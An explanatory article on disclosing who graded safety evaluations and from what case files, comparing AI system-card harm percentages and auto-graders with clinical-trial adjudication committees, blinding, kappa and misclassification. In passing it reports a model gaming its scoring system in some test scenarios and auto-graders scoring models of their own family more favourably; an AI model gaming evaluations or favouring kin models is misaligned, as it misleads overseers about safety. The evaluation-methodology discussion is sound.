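# Disclosure of who graded safety evaluations and with what inputs

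## What does it mean to disclose who graded a safety evaluation, and with what inputs?

A safety evaluation tests whether a product, such as a drug or an AI system, does harm or could do it. The result is usually a number, such as how many patients had heart attacks while taking a drug, or what share of a chatbot's answers were harmful. That number depends on many individual judgments. Someone read a patient's hospital notes and decided that the patient had had a heart attack. A person or a program read an answer about injecting drugs and decided that it was harmful. Disclosing the grading means publishing who made these judgments, how the cases reached the graders, and what material the graders had when they decided.

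The grader is the person or model that gives the verdict on a single case, and an auto-grader is a grader that is an AI model. The evaluator is the organisation or team that designs and runs the whole test. The evaluator and grader can be different parties. For example, a company can write the test questions itself, then pay contractors to mark the answers, or use a model because human experts are slow and expensive. AI developers publish the results in a model report, often titled "system card" or "model card".

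### Where a percentage comes from

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses to harmful requests were harmless, meaning that they did not facilitate the harm the user asked for. About 5.3% were therefore harmful. That share was under 0.5% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where standing instructions accompany the conversation.

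Each response in that 5.3% is the model's answer to a request somebody wrote. Anthropic's requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model answered them without the live product's extra safeguards, so these are not quite the answers a customer would get.

Some rule then picks the cases a grader will see. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to indirectly worded signs of self-harm, five systems answered the same fixed sample of 2,001 prompts, about a fifth of the collection. The rule matters because a different fifth might have given a somewhat different result.

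The case file is the material that a grader receives about one case. *VEILED-SH* used three AI models as graders and gave each one the prompt, a description of the person writing, the setting, the role the system was playing (peer supporter or clinician), a reference policy for a good answer, and the answer itself. Without the description of the person, an inadequate answer could look adequate to a grader.

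The grader compares the case with a rubric, the written criteria for the verdict. In that test, an appropriate response passes in full if it satisfies the whole reference policy and in part if it satisfies only some of it. Any other response fails. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative". In one example it gives, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this kind discouraged drug use but still counted as harmful because of the procedural detail. A more lenient rubric would have changed the percentage even if the model had stayed the same.

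Two graders may disagree, and then someone has to settle the matter. For *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical information, two annotators separately placed 250 responses on a four-level scale, and a further step of adjudication resolved their differences. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. Kappa exists because raw agreement flatters graders when harm is rare. Suppose two graders each flag 2% of responses entirely at random. They will still agree on about 96% of them, since both call nearly everything harmless. The correction is

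κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the graders agree and p_e the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Random graders score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

Last, somebody has to decide what to count. Anthropic counts prompts for single requests and whole conversations for longer exchanges, where one bad turn fails the conversation. The unit isn't always obvious from a headline. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing startup Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its scoring system in 0.8% of cases "across 25 scenarios". But 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of one scenario, so the denominator must be something else, presumably repeated runs.

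A wrong verdict anywhere along the way is a misclassification, and when harm is rare a modest number of them can swamp the result. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), human annotators and an auto-grader made the same 5,000 decisions, each about one record and one category of harm. The published error counts are enough to fill in the whole grid:

| | Auto-grader: harmful | Auto-grader: not harmful | Total |
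|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: harmful | 70 | 76 | 146 |
| Humans: not harmful | 233 | 4,621 | 4,854 |
| Total | 303 | 4,697 | 5,000 |

Going by the humans, 2.9% of the decisions were "harmful". Going by the auto-grader, 6.1% were. That is a doubling, on identical responses, from a grader that agrees with the humans on almost 94% of decisions about whether there was harm at all. (The comparison treats the human labels as correct. If the annotators missed things too, the true rate is different again.)

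### The same chain for a heart attack

Clinical trials have long had this problem. The ADVANCE trial enrolled 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes at 215 centres in 20 countries. It compared a blood-pressure treatment with placebo, and strict blood-sugar control with ordinary control. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) gives enough detail to trace a heart attack from the patient to the final table.

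A case there usually began with a site investigator, the clinician who follows participants at a trial centre and first reports what happens to them. The investigator filled in a "serious event form" and attached supporting documents. Site investigators reported 399 non-fatal heart attacks this way. The reports went to an adjudication committee. *Conducting a clinical study* (Poolman, Hanson and colleagues, 2007) says that such a committee reviews the important outcomes investigators report and determines whether they meet the criteria in the trial's protocol.

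The committee's case file could include heart tracings, laboratory reports, clinical notes and, for deaths, autopsy reports and death certificates, translated where necessary. Its rubric for a heart attack required any two of the following: typical symptoms lasting at least 15 minutes, diagnostic changes on the heart tracing, and raised blood markers of heart damage. The committee could also confirm a heart attack from autopsy findings. It confirmed 306 of the 399 and declined the other 93. It then added 3 that the sites had missed or misclassified, which central searches of the trial's records had found, so ADVANCE counted 309.

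Held (2018), in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*, describes how such committees usually work at large centres. A charter sets out the rules, and an endpoint office collects the documents, checks that they are complete and sends them as one package to two reviewers, who judge the case independently. The case is closed if they agree on everything; otherwise, they either reach a joint decision or pass it to a meeting of senior specialists. In the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, by contrast, the two reviewers discuss each case from the outset, and the committee's chair decides if they cannot agree. Held adds that there is no gold standard for this process and that little published work reports consistently on how the committees operate.

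In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that some other research fields call human graders "adjudicators", and they recommend the literature on adjudication to designers of AI evaluations. They cite Meah, Denvir and colleagues (2020), who explain that misclassification adds noise and possibly bias. An adjudication committee is supposed to reduce misclassification and leave any remaining errors evenly spread across the treatment groups.

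A trial compares groups, so it matters whether wrong verdicts are spread evenly between them. Hata and colleagues explain that if wrong verdicts are infrequent and equally common among patients who took the drug and patients who took the placebo, they may hardly change the comparison. Differential misclassification, where the error rate differs between the groups, is more dangerous. It can happen when a doctor who knows which patients received the treatment, and believes in it, reports fewer heart attacks among them. Read by itself, a percentage like Anthropic's 5.3% is less protected from error than a trial's comparison, because it has no comparison group in which errors could balance out, and any net error changes the figure directly. Using such percentages to rank models brings back the risk of differential misclassification, since a grader may judge one model more leniently than another.

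### What a reader would need to be told

Disclosing who graded a safety evaluation means reporting the graders' number, qualifications, employer and pay, and any stake they have in the result, as well as their job title. The annotators in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* were full-time professional data annotators, recruited through internal vendor channels and paid above the local minimum wage. These details describe their employment, but a reader can't judge from them whether the annotators would recognise a dangerous dosage. For an auto-grader, the equivalent details are the model's name and version, any modification to it, the instructions it received, and the company that built it, which corresponds to a human grader's employer.

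A reader also needs to know the rule that decided which cases the graders saw, because graders cannot correct a case they never see. In ADVANCE, the committee struck out 93 reported heart attacks and added 3. The sites may have missed very few, but the committee reviewed every reported event, whereas it could add an unreported one only if a search found it first. In *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes*, a safety analysis of a diabetes drug, cases could reach the expert panel through site reports, database queries for events the sites might not have reported, or monitoring staff and panel members. A reader who knows those routes can at least judge how likely a missed event was.

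Disclosure also covers what the case file contained and what was removed from it. Some information is removed deliberately to blind the graders, which means withholding facts that could bias their verdict, such as which treatment a patient received or which model wrote an answer. In the aspirin trial, staff redact the records for this purpose before the committee sees them. It helps to know exactly which facts were withheld. The ADVANCE committee did not know the treatment, but it did know the site investigator's diagnosis when it made its own, and knowing a first opinion may well influence the second.

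Blinding can also exist mainly on paper. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* describes a Danish heart-attack trial whose protocol blinds the committee to each patient's group, and then concedes that in most cases a member could work out the group from the medical record. Something similar can happen with AI. Deleting a model's name from a transcript leaves its style in place, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which auto-graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably. Presumably that is why the three graders in *VEILED-SH* share no model family with the five systems under test. (One of the three, Gemini-3.5-Flash, did help to produce the reference policies that it then graded against, a fact that a reader can weigh only because the paper includes it.)

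Finally, a reader needs to know how graders' disagreements were resolved. McCaslin and colleagues note that a majority vote can hide a legitimate dissent, while a single decision-maker can gain too much influence over the result. Either method yields one verdict per case, so the final percentage doesn't show which was used.

Anthropic answers these questions only in part for its 94.67% figure. It defines a harmless response, lists the languages, explains the strictness of the grading, and refers to its earlier report on Claude Opus 5 for a largely similar method. It does not name a grader, human or model, alongside the figure.

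### Disclosure, quality and independence

The 94.67% could still be correct. Disclosure concerns what a reader can find out about the grading, which is separate from whether the verdicts are correct. A company could have careful specialists read every response and publish only the percentage. The grading would be just as good, but an outsider could not tell that figure from a careless one.

The reverse case, good disclosure of poor grading, is easier to document. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* is unusually open about its auto-grader and includes a tally of every error, which shows that the grader raised more than three false alarms for each harmful response it correctly caught. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard rates only reporting. A model report can comply with it even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", provided that outside reviewers get enough information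 to discover the flaws. A good mark for disclosure is therefore a reason to examine the grading, but doesn't show that the grading is good.

Independence is a separate matter, and concerns whether the graders, or the evaluator who employs them, have a stake in the result. Poolman and colleagues write that where a trial cannot blind its committee, the committee's independence prevents bias. That seems too strong, because a surgeon with no money in a trial and no tie to its organisers can still believe in the new implant. Independence removes some of the motives for bias, whereas blinding withholds the information a grader would need to act on them. An independent grader can also be bad at the job or have too little information about the case.

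In AI, "independent" usually describes the evaluator. Most of the evaluations in Anthropic's report took place in-house. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, which are outside the company whose system they assess, amid many questions about how independent the field is. Whether an evaluator is independent rarely has a yes-or-no answer, and Gray Swan is an example. According to UA.News, Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose open models were among the worst in Gray Swan's own ranking, and Anthropic lists it among the outside testers of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Even an evaluator with no such ties could use an auto-grader made by the company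 it is testing, and readers would learn this only if somebody disclosed the grader.

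## How often do clinical trials report who judged their outcomes and what they were given?

The broadest count of how often trial reports contain these details comes from *Inadequate planning and reporting of adjudication committees in clinical trials* (2009). Dechartres, Boutron and colleagues searched five high-impact medical journals for randomised trials from 2004 and 2005 that measured clinical events, such as heart attacks. Of the 314 reports they found, 105 (33.4%) mentioned an adjudication committee. Readers could find out what data the committee had received for only 47.4% of the committees. Most of the cases that committees judged (93.3%) were events that site investigators had identified.

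Multiplying the two reporting rates gives 0.334 × 0.474 ≈ 0.158, so in about one report in six, a reader could learn both that a committee existed and what information it was given. This assumes that the 47.4% refers to the same 105 committees, which can't be quite right, since 49 out of 105 is 46.7% and 50 out of 105 is 47.6%. Perhaps a few committees were left out of that count. The total closest to 105 that fits is 97, with 46 committees making up the 47.4%, and 46 of the 314 reports would be about one in seven.

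A committee's inputs can bias its verdict even when its members don't know who received which treatment. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes one way this can happen in trials where people know the treatment. The committee may need a written account of what happened to the patient, and sometimes the only person who can write it knows which treatment the patient received. That knowledge can influence the account, which can in turn affect the committee's verdict.

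How cases reach adjudicators also matters. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* examines the ENOS stroke trial, in which adjudicators saw only events reported by site investigators who knew each patient's treatment. Adjudication could therefore reduce the number of serious events but not raise it. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* found some trials in which adjudicators reviewed an additional subset of events, and some in which they assessed every participant. Readers can't tell which of these arrangements a trial used from the statement that "a committee adjudicated events" alone.

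### Committees and the risk of a wrong verdict

Dechartres and colleagues also sorted the trials by how likely a wrong verdict was. Low-risk trials had a "hard" main outcome, meaning one that left little room for judgement. Trials with a subjective main outcome were medium risk if the treatment was blinded and high risk if it was not. Committees appeared in 29.6% of reports of low-risk trials, 47.5% of medium-risk and 31% of high-risk.

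The rate falls back in the high-risk group almost to the level of trials whose outcomes needed little judgement. This is striking because a committee has the most to offer in that group. A committee can read a patient's records without knowing the treatment, whereas the surgeon knows which operation she performed. If trial teams set up committees where bias threatened most, the rate would rise from group to group. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, by Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, found no average difference in results. But it suggests that committees may matter most where on-site assessors know the treatment and misclassification is likely, which makes the drop more important.

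Money and organisation may explain part of the pattern. *Adjudication-related processes are underreported and lack standardization in clinical trials* (2014) reviewed 161 trials concerning blood clots in the veins. The odds of reporting an adjudication committee were 8.6 times as high in trials run at several centres, after adjusting for other features of the trials (plausible range 2.7 to 27.8). They were 3.7 times as high in trials with a board monitoring the safety data, and about a third as high in open-label trials, where people knew the treatment, as in other trials. Committees seem to be more common in large, well-organised trials, which are not necessarily the ones where judgments of outcomes are most exposed to bias.

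Practical obstacles could account for some of the rest. A committee that needs a photograph or video can't judge an outcome if the clinics can't supply one. A committee also has nothing to judge for some subjective outcomes, such as a patient's own rating of pain. The second obstacle is a weaker explanation here, though, because Dechartres and colleagues looked only at trials that measured clinical events.

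Trials that didn't report a committee may still have had one, since a journal article is short and may leave out how outcomes were adjudicated. In *Reporting of Methods Used to Ascertain Adverse Events of Special Interest*, Hong, Rowhani-Farid and colleagues examined 64 pivotal trials of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018 and 2019. They looked for descriptions of "adverse events of special interest", the side effects that a sponsor often singles out in advance for closer watching. These descriptions appeared in 84.4% of the clinical study reports, the long technical documents behind the trials, and in 51.6% of the protocols, but in only 15.6% of the journal articles.

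The lower rate in the high-risk group could therefore reflect worse reporting rather than fewer committees, if teams running unblinded trials were worse at describing their committees. Dechartres and colleagues conclude only that the *reporting* of committees does not match the risk. Either way, a reader can't credit a trial with a safeguard that the article doesn't mention.

### Who judged, in trials where people knew the treatment

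People other than committees also judge trial outcomes. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at who assessed each trial's main outcome and whether that person knew which treatment the patient had received. They took 258 phase III trials, the late-stage kind most likely to affect patient care, from four general medical journals in 2010. They classed 152 of these as "open", meaning that at least some of the patients, carers or assessors knew who was getting which treatment. In 27 of the open trials the main outcome needed no assessment, nearly always because it was death from any cause, which left 125 trials where someone had to assess it.

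Of the 125 teams, 33 (26%) stated that they used blinded assessment, 28 (22%) made clear that they did not, and 64 (51%) gave no information. Separately, 22 of the 125 (18%) did not state who did the assessing. The counts for each type of assessor follow.

| Who assessed the main outcome | Trials | Blinded | Not blinded | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | 21 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
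| Carer or physician | 25 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Participant | 22 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| More than one of these | 35 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Not stated | 22 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

An independent assessor here is someone who had no other involvement with the participants, a definition that would cover most adjudication committees. Using one makes blinding much easier, and 15 of the 21 teams that did so reported blinding. In 18 of the 22 trials where the team did not say who judged the outcomes, it also did not say whether the judge knew the treatment, so readers can tell almost nothing about how those outcomes were judged.

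Teams running open trials have more reason than others to look for an independent assessor, but 17% of open trials used one, about the same as the 18% of double-blind trials that did. Kahan and colleagues point out that Dechartres and colleagues had found much the same with committees. Naturally occurring events, such as heart attacks, were a partial exception, with independent assessment used in 43% of open trials (about 12 of 28) and 27% of double-blind trials (about 8 of 30). These numbers are too small to rely on, but the exception deserves some weight because it concerns the kind of outcome that committees usually judge.

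The label "double-blind" does not reliably show who was blinded. Among the 100 double-blind trials whose main outcome needed assessment, 54 teams did not state whether the assessor was blinded and 23 did not say who the assessor was. Kahan and colleagues also found one self-described double-blind trial in which carers or physicians knew the treatment. *Who knew?* proposes a standard table to accompany the label. It has a row for each group of people in the trial, and columns for what information the team withheld from them, how it did so, and whether the blinding broke down. In the sample entry for outcome assessors, the team withholds the purpose of the study and the participants' characteristics as well as the treatment. Outcome adjudicators have a supplementary row, which is not required of every blinded trial.

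### Who decided that a drug caused harm

In a safety evaluation, the judgement that matters is often whether a side effect occurred or whether the drug caused it. Reporting on that judgement is even worse. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing up randomised trials, cites a review of 184 drug trials published in four leading journals in 2015 and 2016. The review is apparently *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (2019). In 28% of the trials, the team gave no details of how it collected data on harms. In 89%, it did not report who decided whether the drug caused a harm.

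That second figure is probably the closest thing in the medical literature to a measure of how often graders go undisclosed. Suppose a patient on a new drug develops liver failure and an investigator decides that an old infection caused it. The case may then not be counted as a drug-related harm. It matters whether that investigator worked for the manufacturer, treated the patient, or sat on an outside panel that did not know which treatment the patient received. In about nine trials out of ten, the published article did not report this.

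A side effect has to be detected before it can be judged, and Hong and colleagues distinguish two ways of detecting one. A trial team can wait for patients to volunteer complaints in answer to a general question, or it can check everyone for a particular problem with a questionnaire or a laboratory test. The choice can change how many events a trial records, even for the same drug. Of the 322 adverse events of special interest in their sample, teams actively checked for 230 and relied on volunteered reports for 30. Hong and colleagues could not determine the method for the other 62 (19.3%), even though they had protocols, data collection forms and clinical study reports to search, so lack of journal space can't explain the gap. Their sample may also make reporting look better than it is, since only 31 of the 107 drugs they screened had such documents in public.

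*Reporting of harm in randomized controlled trials evaluating stents* examined 132 reports on stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. Only 29 (22%) explained how adverse event data were collected, and 46 (35%) described assessment by an adjudication committee. Reports on drug-releasing stents described committee assessment more often (55%) than those on bare metal stents (17%). Perhaps newer commercial devices attracted larger and better-funded trials, which would fit the pattern in the blood-clot trials.

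### Has the gap narrowed?

The audits can't show whether reporting has improved, because none of them repeats the 2009 count on later trials from the same journals. Only the review of blood-clot trials appears to show progress. In that review, 111 of 161 trials (68.9%) reported a committee, about double the rate Dechartres and colleagues found. But it covered a single specialty, and its trials dated from 2003 to mid-2012, a period that overlaps with theirs. The difference may be due more to the specialty than to the date.

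All but one of those 111 reports described their committee as "independent or blinded", a category that combines two different safeguards. Only 16 (14.4%) explained how the committee reached its decisions, and only 5 (4.5%) addressed whether anyone had assessed the reliability of the verdicts, for example with an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

Held wrote in 2018 that there was no gold standard for adjudication, that definitions of events had varied between studies, and that a single study would often include several definitions of bleeding so that its results could be compared with those of others. The evidence on harms from 2015 and 2016 is no more encouraging. It has probably become normal in some specialties to mention committees, but there is much less reason to think that readers now learn what those committees saw or how they decided.

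### What the current guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines have at least become more specific. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the main standard for reporting the results of randomised trials, lists a minimum of 30 items for every report. It asks authors to state "who was blinded after assignment to interventions", with outcome assessors among the examples, and how the blinding was done (CONSORT, 2025). The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that authors should report who assessed harms, who coded each harm and graded its severity, and whether these people knew which treatment was given. Following this advice would close much of the reporting gap found in the review of 184 trials.

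However, the CONSORT checklist has no item for adjudication committees, and its items on blinding do not cover what records an assessor received. The guidance on conflicts of interest applies only to an article's authors, so it does not cover a committee member who isn't an author, even if the sponsor pays her. Readers also cannot rely on authors' declarations. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of randomised trials in which half of the 203 authors on industry-funded trials had undisclosed financial conflicts, as did 30% of the 115 authors on other trials.

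SPIRIT, the companion standard for trial protocols, which researchers write before a trial produces results, does name the committee. One of the 34 items in the *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, as explained in the *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, calls for the "composition, roles, and responsibilities" of several groups, including the endpoint adjudication committee. The wording covers who sits on the committee and what they do, but doesn't mention the case file. Since CONSORT calls for trial reports to state where the protocol can be found, readers of a trial's results should be able to look up the committee there.

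In 2009, Dechartres and colleagues proposed recommendations for planning and reporting adjudication committees. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of reporting guidelines, lists their paper as guidance for these committees. Trial teams have therefore been able to find the recommendations for years, but they lack the standing of a CONSORT item, which every author has to complete.

Drug regulators work from common technical requirements written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) covers the conduct of trials. (ICH adopted a newer final version in June 2026.) In the 2025 text, ICH advises that adjudication committees should typically be blind to treatment even if nobody else in the trial is. A committee whose work could affect the reliability of the results should have members with relevant expertise and "managed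 conflicts of interest", follow written operating procedures such as a charter, and document its decisions. Any agreement between the sponsor and the committee should be in writing before the work starts.

This list is fuller than CONSORT's or SPIRIT's, but it is meant to ensure that the records exist, not that they are published. A sponsor could follow all of this advice and still keep the charter and the decisions in its own files, available to inspectors on request but not to the journal's readers.

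### A protocol that discloses well

Nuthall, Rodriquez and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, show how much a team can disclose in a few paragraphs. Their trial, neoGASTRIC, involves premature babies fed milk through a stomach tube. Many neonatal units in the UK and Australia regularly draw out and measure the babies' stomach contents, partly in the hope of predicting necrotising enterocolitis, a serious gut disease. The trial tests whether stopping this routine measurement lets babies reach full feeds sooner without more of them getting the disease.

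Staff and parents can't avoid knowing whether a baby's stomach contents are being measured, so neoGASTRIC falls into the high-risk category that Dechartres and colleagues worried about. The team expects the disease in about 3% of babies and planned for 3,520 babies in each group. To call the change safe, they must rule out an increase of more than 1.5 percentage points. That is about 53 extra cases in one group, so a few dozen doubtful diagnoses could strongly affect the result.

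The protocol therefore sends these diagnoses to a Blinded Endpoint Review Committee of medical experts in the relevant conditions. Nuthall and colleagues disclose that all the reviewers are co-applicants on the trial, meaning they helped to seek its funding. The team accepts reviewers who are not independent because those who don't know a baby's group have little opportunity to favour one side. No reviewer judges a baby who received care at the reviewer's own hospital. Apart from being co-applicants, the reviewers are to have no financial conflicts of interest.

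Disclosing that reasoning is useful largely because readers can then disagree with it. Someone who thinks co-applicants are too invested in the trial has the facts to say so, and would not have had them if the report had simply called the committee "blinded". It was also sensible to keep reviewers from judging cases from their own hospital, because a doctor might recognise a baby even from anonymised notes and remember which group the baby was in.

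The protocol also describes what reviewers receive. Sites must report any baby who has been treated for signs of gut disease for at least five days, or who dies or moves to another hospital with such signs. They must also report confirmed or suspected infections that begin more than three days after birth. Reviewers use the trial's standard forms and, if necessary, anonymised medical notes. The committee's charter is in a supplementary file. These details help a reader see where errors might arise. For example, a baby with milder signs who recovered after three days of treatment would presumably never reach the committee, and the doctors who decide when to stop treatment know which trial group the baby is in.

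Even with a baby's name removed, a run of six-hourly stomach measurements in the notes would reveal the baby's group. Nuthall and colleagues reduce this problem somewhat, because staff may measure stomach contents in either group once they suspect the disease, so measurements from that point on reveal less. Earlier pages might still reveal the group unless someone removes the measurements before the reviewers see them.

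## Does the choice of judge or of cases change a trial's result?

Disclosing who judged a trial's outcomes, and from what records, matters only if another judge or another set of cases could have given a different result. Researchers can test the effect of the judge fairly directly, because many trials have two verdicts on the same event, one from the site investigator and one from the adjudication committee. They analyse the trial once with each set of verdicts and compare the results. The effect of the cases is harder to test, because unselected cases usually have no verdict to compare.

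### Two verdicts on the same trials

Ndounga Diakou and colleagues compared the two sets of verdicts in 47 trials, with 275,078 patients between them. Every trial measured an event that took some judgement to identify. The comparison uses odds ratios. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 80 of the first group and 100 of the second have a heart attack. The odds of a heart attack are 80 to 920 (0.087) on the drug and 100 to 900 (0.111) on the placebo. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.78, and the further this falls below 1, the more protective the drug looks. Each trial in the review had two odds ratios, which the reviewers combined:

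ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from site investigators ÷ odds ratio from the committee

A ratio below 1 means the new treatment looked better under the site investigators' verdicts than under the committee's. A ratio of 1 means the choice of judge did not change the estimated effect.

The pooled ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.97 to 1.04. The ratios varied no more from trial to trial than chance would explain, which is evidence against the idea that committees often change results a lot but in opposite directions that cancel out.

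The results are less clear when the trials are split by whether the site investigators knew which treatment each patient received and by how cases reached the committee.

| Site investigators | Source of the committee's cases | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Not separated | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Not blinded | Found independently of the sites | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
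| Not blinded | Reported by the sites | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

Almost three-quarters of the trials had blinded site investigators, whom knowledge of the treatment could not bias, and the overall average mostly describes those trials. In the two trials where the committee's cases did not depend on unblinded investigators, the sites' odds ratio was about a quarter lower than the committee's, so the sites made the treatment look better. Two trials are very little evidence, however, and the interval includes 1. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues report that the three groups of trials differ by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.03), although *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* quotes a higher P value from the same review (P = 0.07), perhaps for blinding alone.

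The ratio of 1.11 is odd because biased investigators would be expected to favor the treatment, yet sites that knew who received it made it look, if anything, slightly worse than the committee did. This could be chance, or the sites may have reported some doubtful events in both groups, which diluted a real benefit until the committee removed them.

The evidence from stroke trials is similar. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* brings together 12 studies, including the same team's earlier review of 15 trials. Across those 15, the treatment effect based on the sites' verdicts divided by the effect based on the committee's was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09). In three of the larger trials, replacing site verdicts with committee verdicts changed the hazard ratio only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, from 0.85 to 0.86 and from 0.76 to 0.75. Hazard ratios compare how quickly events occur in two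 groups and can be read much like odds ratios. The committees counted slightly fewer events than the sites, but the reduction was similar in both treatment groups. None of the trials the reviewers examined would have reached a different conclusion without its committee.

Verdicts differed more when the question left more room for opinion. In the ENOS stroke trial, site investigators and adjudicators each rated how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event, on a five-step scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". They agreed on 54% of events, and the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31. In 89% of the drug trials from 2015 and 2016, whoever made this kind of judgement went unnamed.

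### How many wrong verdicts it takes

Godolphin, Bath and colleagues, in *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, used simulation to find out how much error it would take to distort a result. They took patient data from five stroke trials and treated the committee's verdicts as correct. Then they altered some verdicts at random, always in the treatment's favour. For yes-or-no outcomes, they added events for some control patients who had none and removed events from some treated patients. They increased the share of altered patients in steps of 0.1%, ran each step 1,000 times, and stopped when the treatment effect differed clearly from the one based on the committee's verdicts.

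In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, differential misclassification (errors that differ between treatment groups) was enough to distort the result when it affected between 2.1% and 6% of patients. The share was smaller in larger trials because they can detect a smaller shift.

Evenly spread errors affected results far less. One hypothetical trial had 5,000 patients, 1,000 events and a relative risk of 0.82 (the share of treated patients who had an event divided by the share of control patients who did). Godolphin and colleagues had to turn 649 of the events into non-events before the benefit stopped being statistically significant. They conclude that a large blinded trial may not need a committee.

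That result is more reassuring about missed events than about false ones, because the simulation only removed real events. Removing the same share of events from each group leaves the relative risk unchanged, but adding the same number of false events to each moves it toward 1. If two groups of 1,000 patients had 100 and 80 real heart attacks, adding 100 false ones to each would make the counts 200 and 180 and raise the relative risk from 0.80 to 0.90. Evenly spread errors can also hide a real difference in treatment effect between types of patient. *Central masked adjudication of stroke diagnosis at trial entry offered no advantage* (Godolphin, Hepburn and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation based on ENOS in which increasing errors about each patient's type of stroke to 20 times the observed level had little effect on the trial's results. But when the simulation included a treatment effect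 that differed strongly by type of stroke, that difference shrank as errors increased.

Much therefore depends on how often errors favour one group. Godolphin and colleagues cite a review by Hróbjartsson and others of trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 36% when the outcome was a subjective yes-or-no judgement. The pooled ratio of 1.00 doesn't contradict this, because in most of the 47 trials neither the site investigators nor the committee knew which treatment patients had received.

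An unblinded assessor is not always biased. In MR CLEAN, an open-label stroke trial, a research nurse telephoned patients to score their disability, and a blinded committee later reviewed recordings of the calls. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, found that the nurse's score was higher than the committee's for 7.2% of patients and lower for 3.4%. The errors did not favour either treatment group or affect the estimated benefit. A trained assessor using a well-defined scale may be harder to sway than a doctor deciding whether a vague symptom counts.

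### Events the committee never sees

Most comparisons of sites and committees share a weakness, which an invented trial can illustrate. Of the 1,000 patients in each group, 100 in the control group and 80 in the treated group have a heart attack, so the true relative risk is 0.80. The site investigators know who is taking the drug and believe it works. They report 90% of the heart attacks in the control group but only 70% in the treated group, perhaps because they attribute treated patients' chest pain to indigestion. They report no false events.

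| | Control group | Treated group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True heart attacks | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Reported by the sites | 90 | 56 | 0.62 |
| Confirmed by the committee | 90 | 56 | 0.62 |
| Never reported | 10 | 24 | – |

The blinded, expert committee judges every case correctly. All 146 reported events are real heart attacks, so it confirms them all, and the relative risk stays at 56 ÷ 90 = 0.62. The drug appears to prevent 38% of heart attacks instead of the true 20% because nobody sent the other 34 heart attacks to the committee.

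The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The sites and the committee give identical verdicts, so the trial's ratio of odds ratios is exactly 1.00, and the trial would count as evidence in a review like that of Ndounga Diakou and colleagues that the choice of judge makes no difference. Cohen's kappa can't be calculated for the 146 cases because both judges called every one a heart attack, so agreement expected by chance is 100% and the formula divides by zero. Comparing the sites' reports with the truth for all 2,000 patients, if that were possible, would give 98.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.89, which is within the range of 0.89 to 0.97 that Godolphin and colleagues found between sites and committees in their five real trials.

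The bias appears only if someone looks for heart attacks without relying on the sites. A committee that found all 180 would get an odds ratio of 0.78, against 0.60 from the site reports, and the ratio of odds ratios would be 0.77. These numbers are made up, so their closeness to the 0.76 in the Cochrane review is a coincidence. But the two real trials could at least have exposed missed events, unlike the ten trials where unblinded sites supplied the cases, whatever ratio those ten produced.

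Errors can still distort a result when they are equally common in both groups. If the sites missed a fifth of heart attacks in each group, they would report 80 and 64. The relative risk would still be 0.80, but the drug would seem to prevent 16 heart attacks per 1,000 patients instead of 20. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, used simulations and theory to examine case selection, assuming equal error rates in both groups. They found that having central assessors judge only suspected events typically increases bias, and they advise against it unless the threshold for suspecting an event is extremely low.

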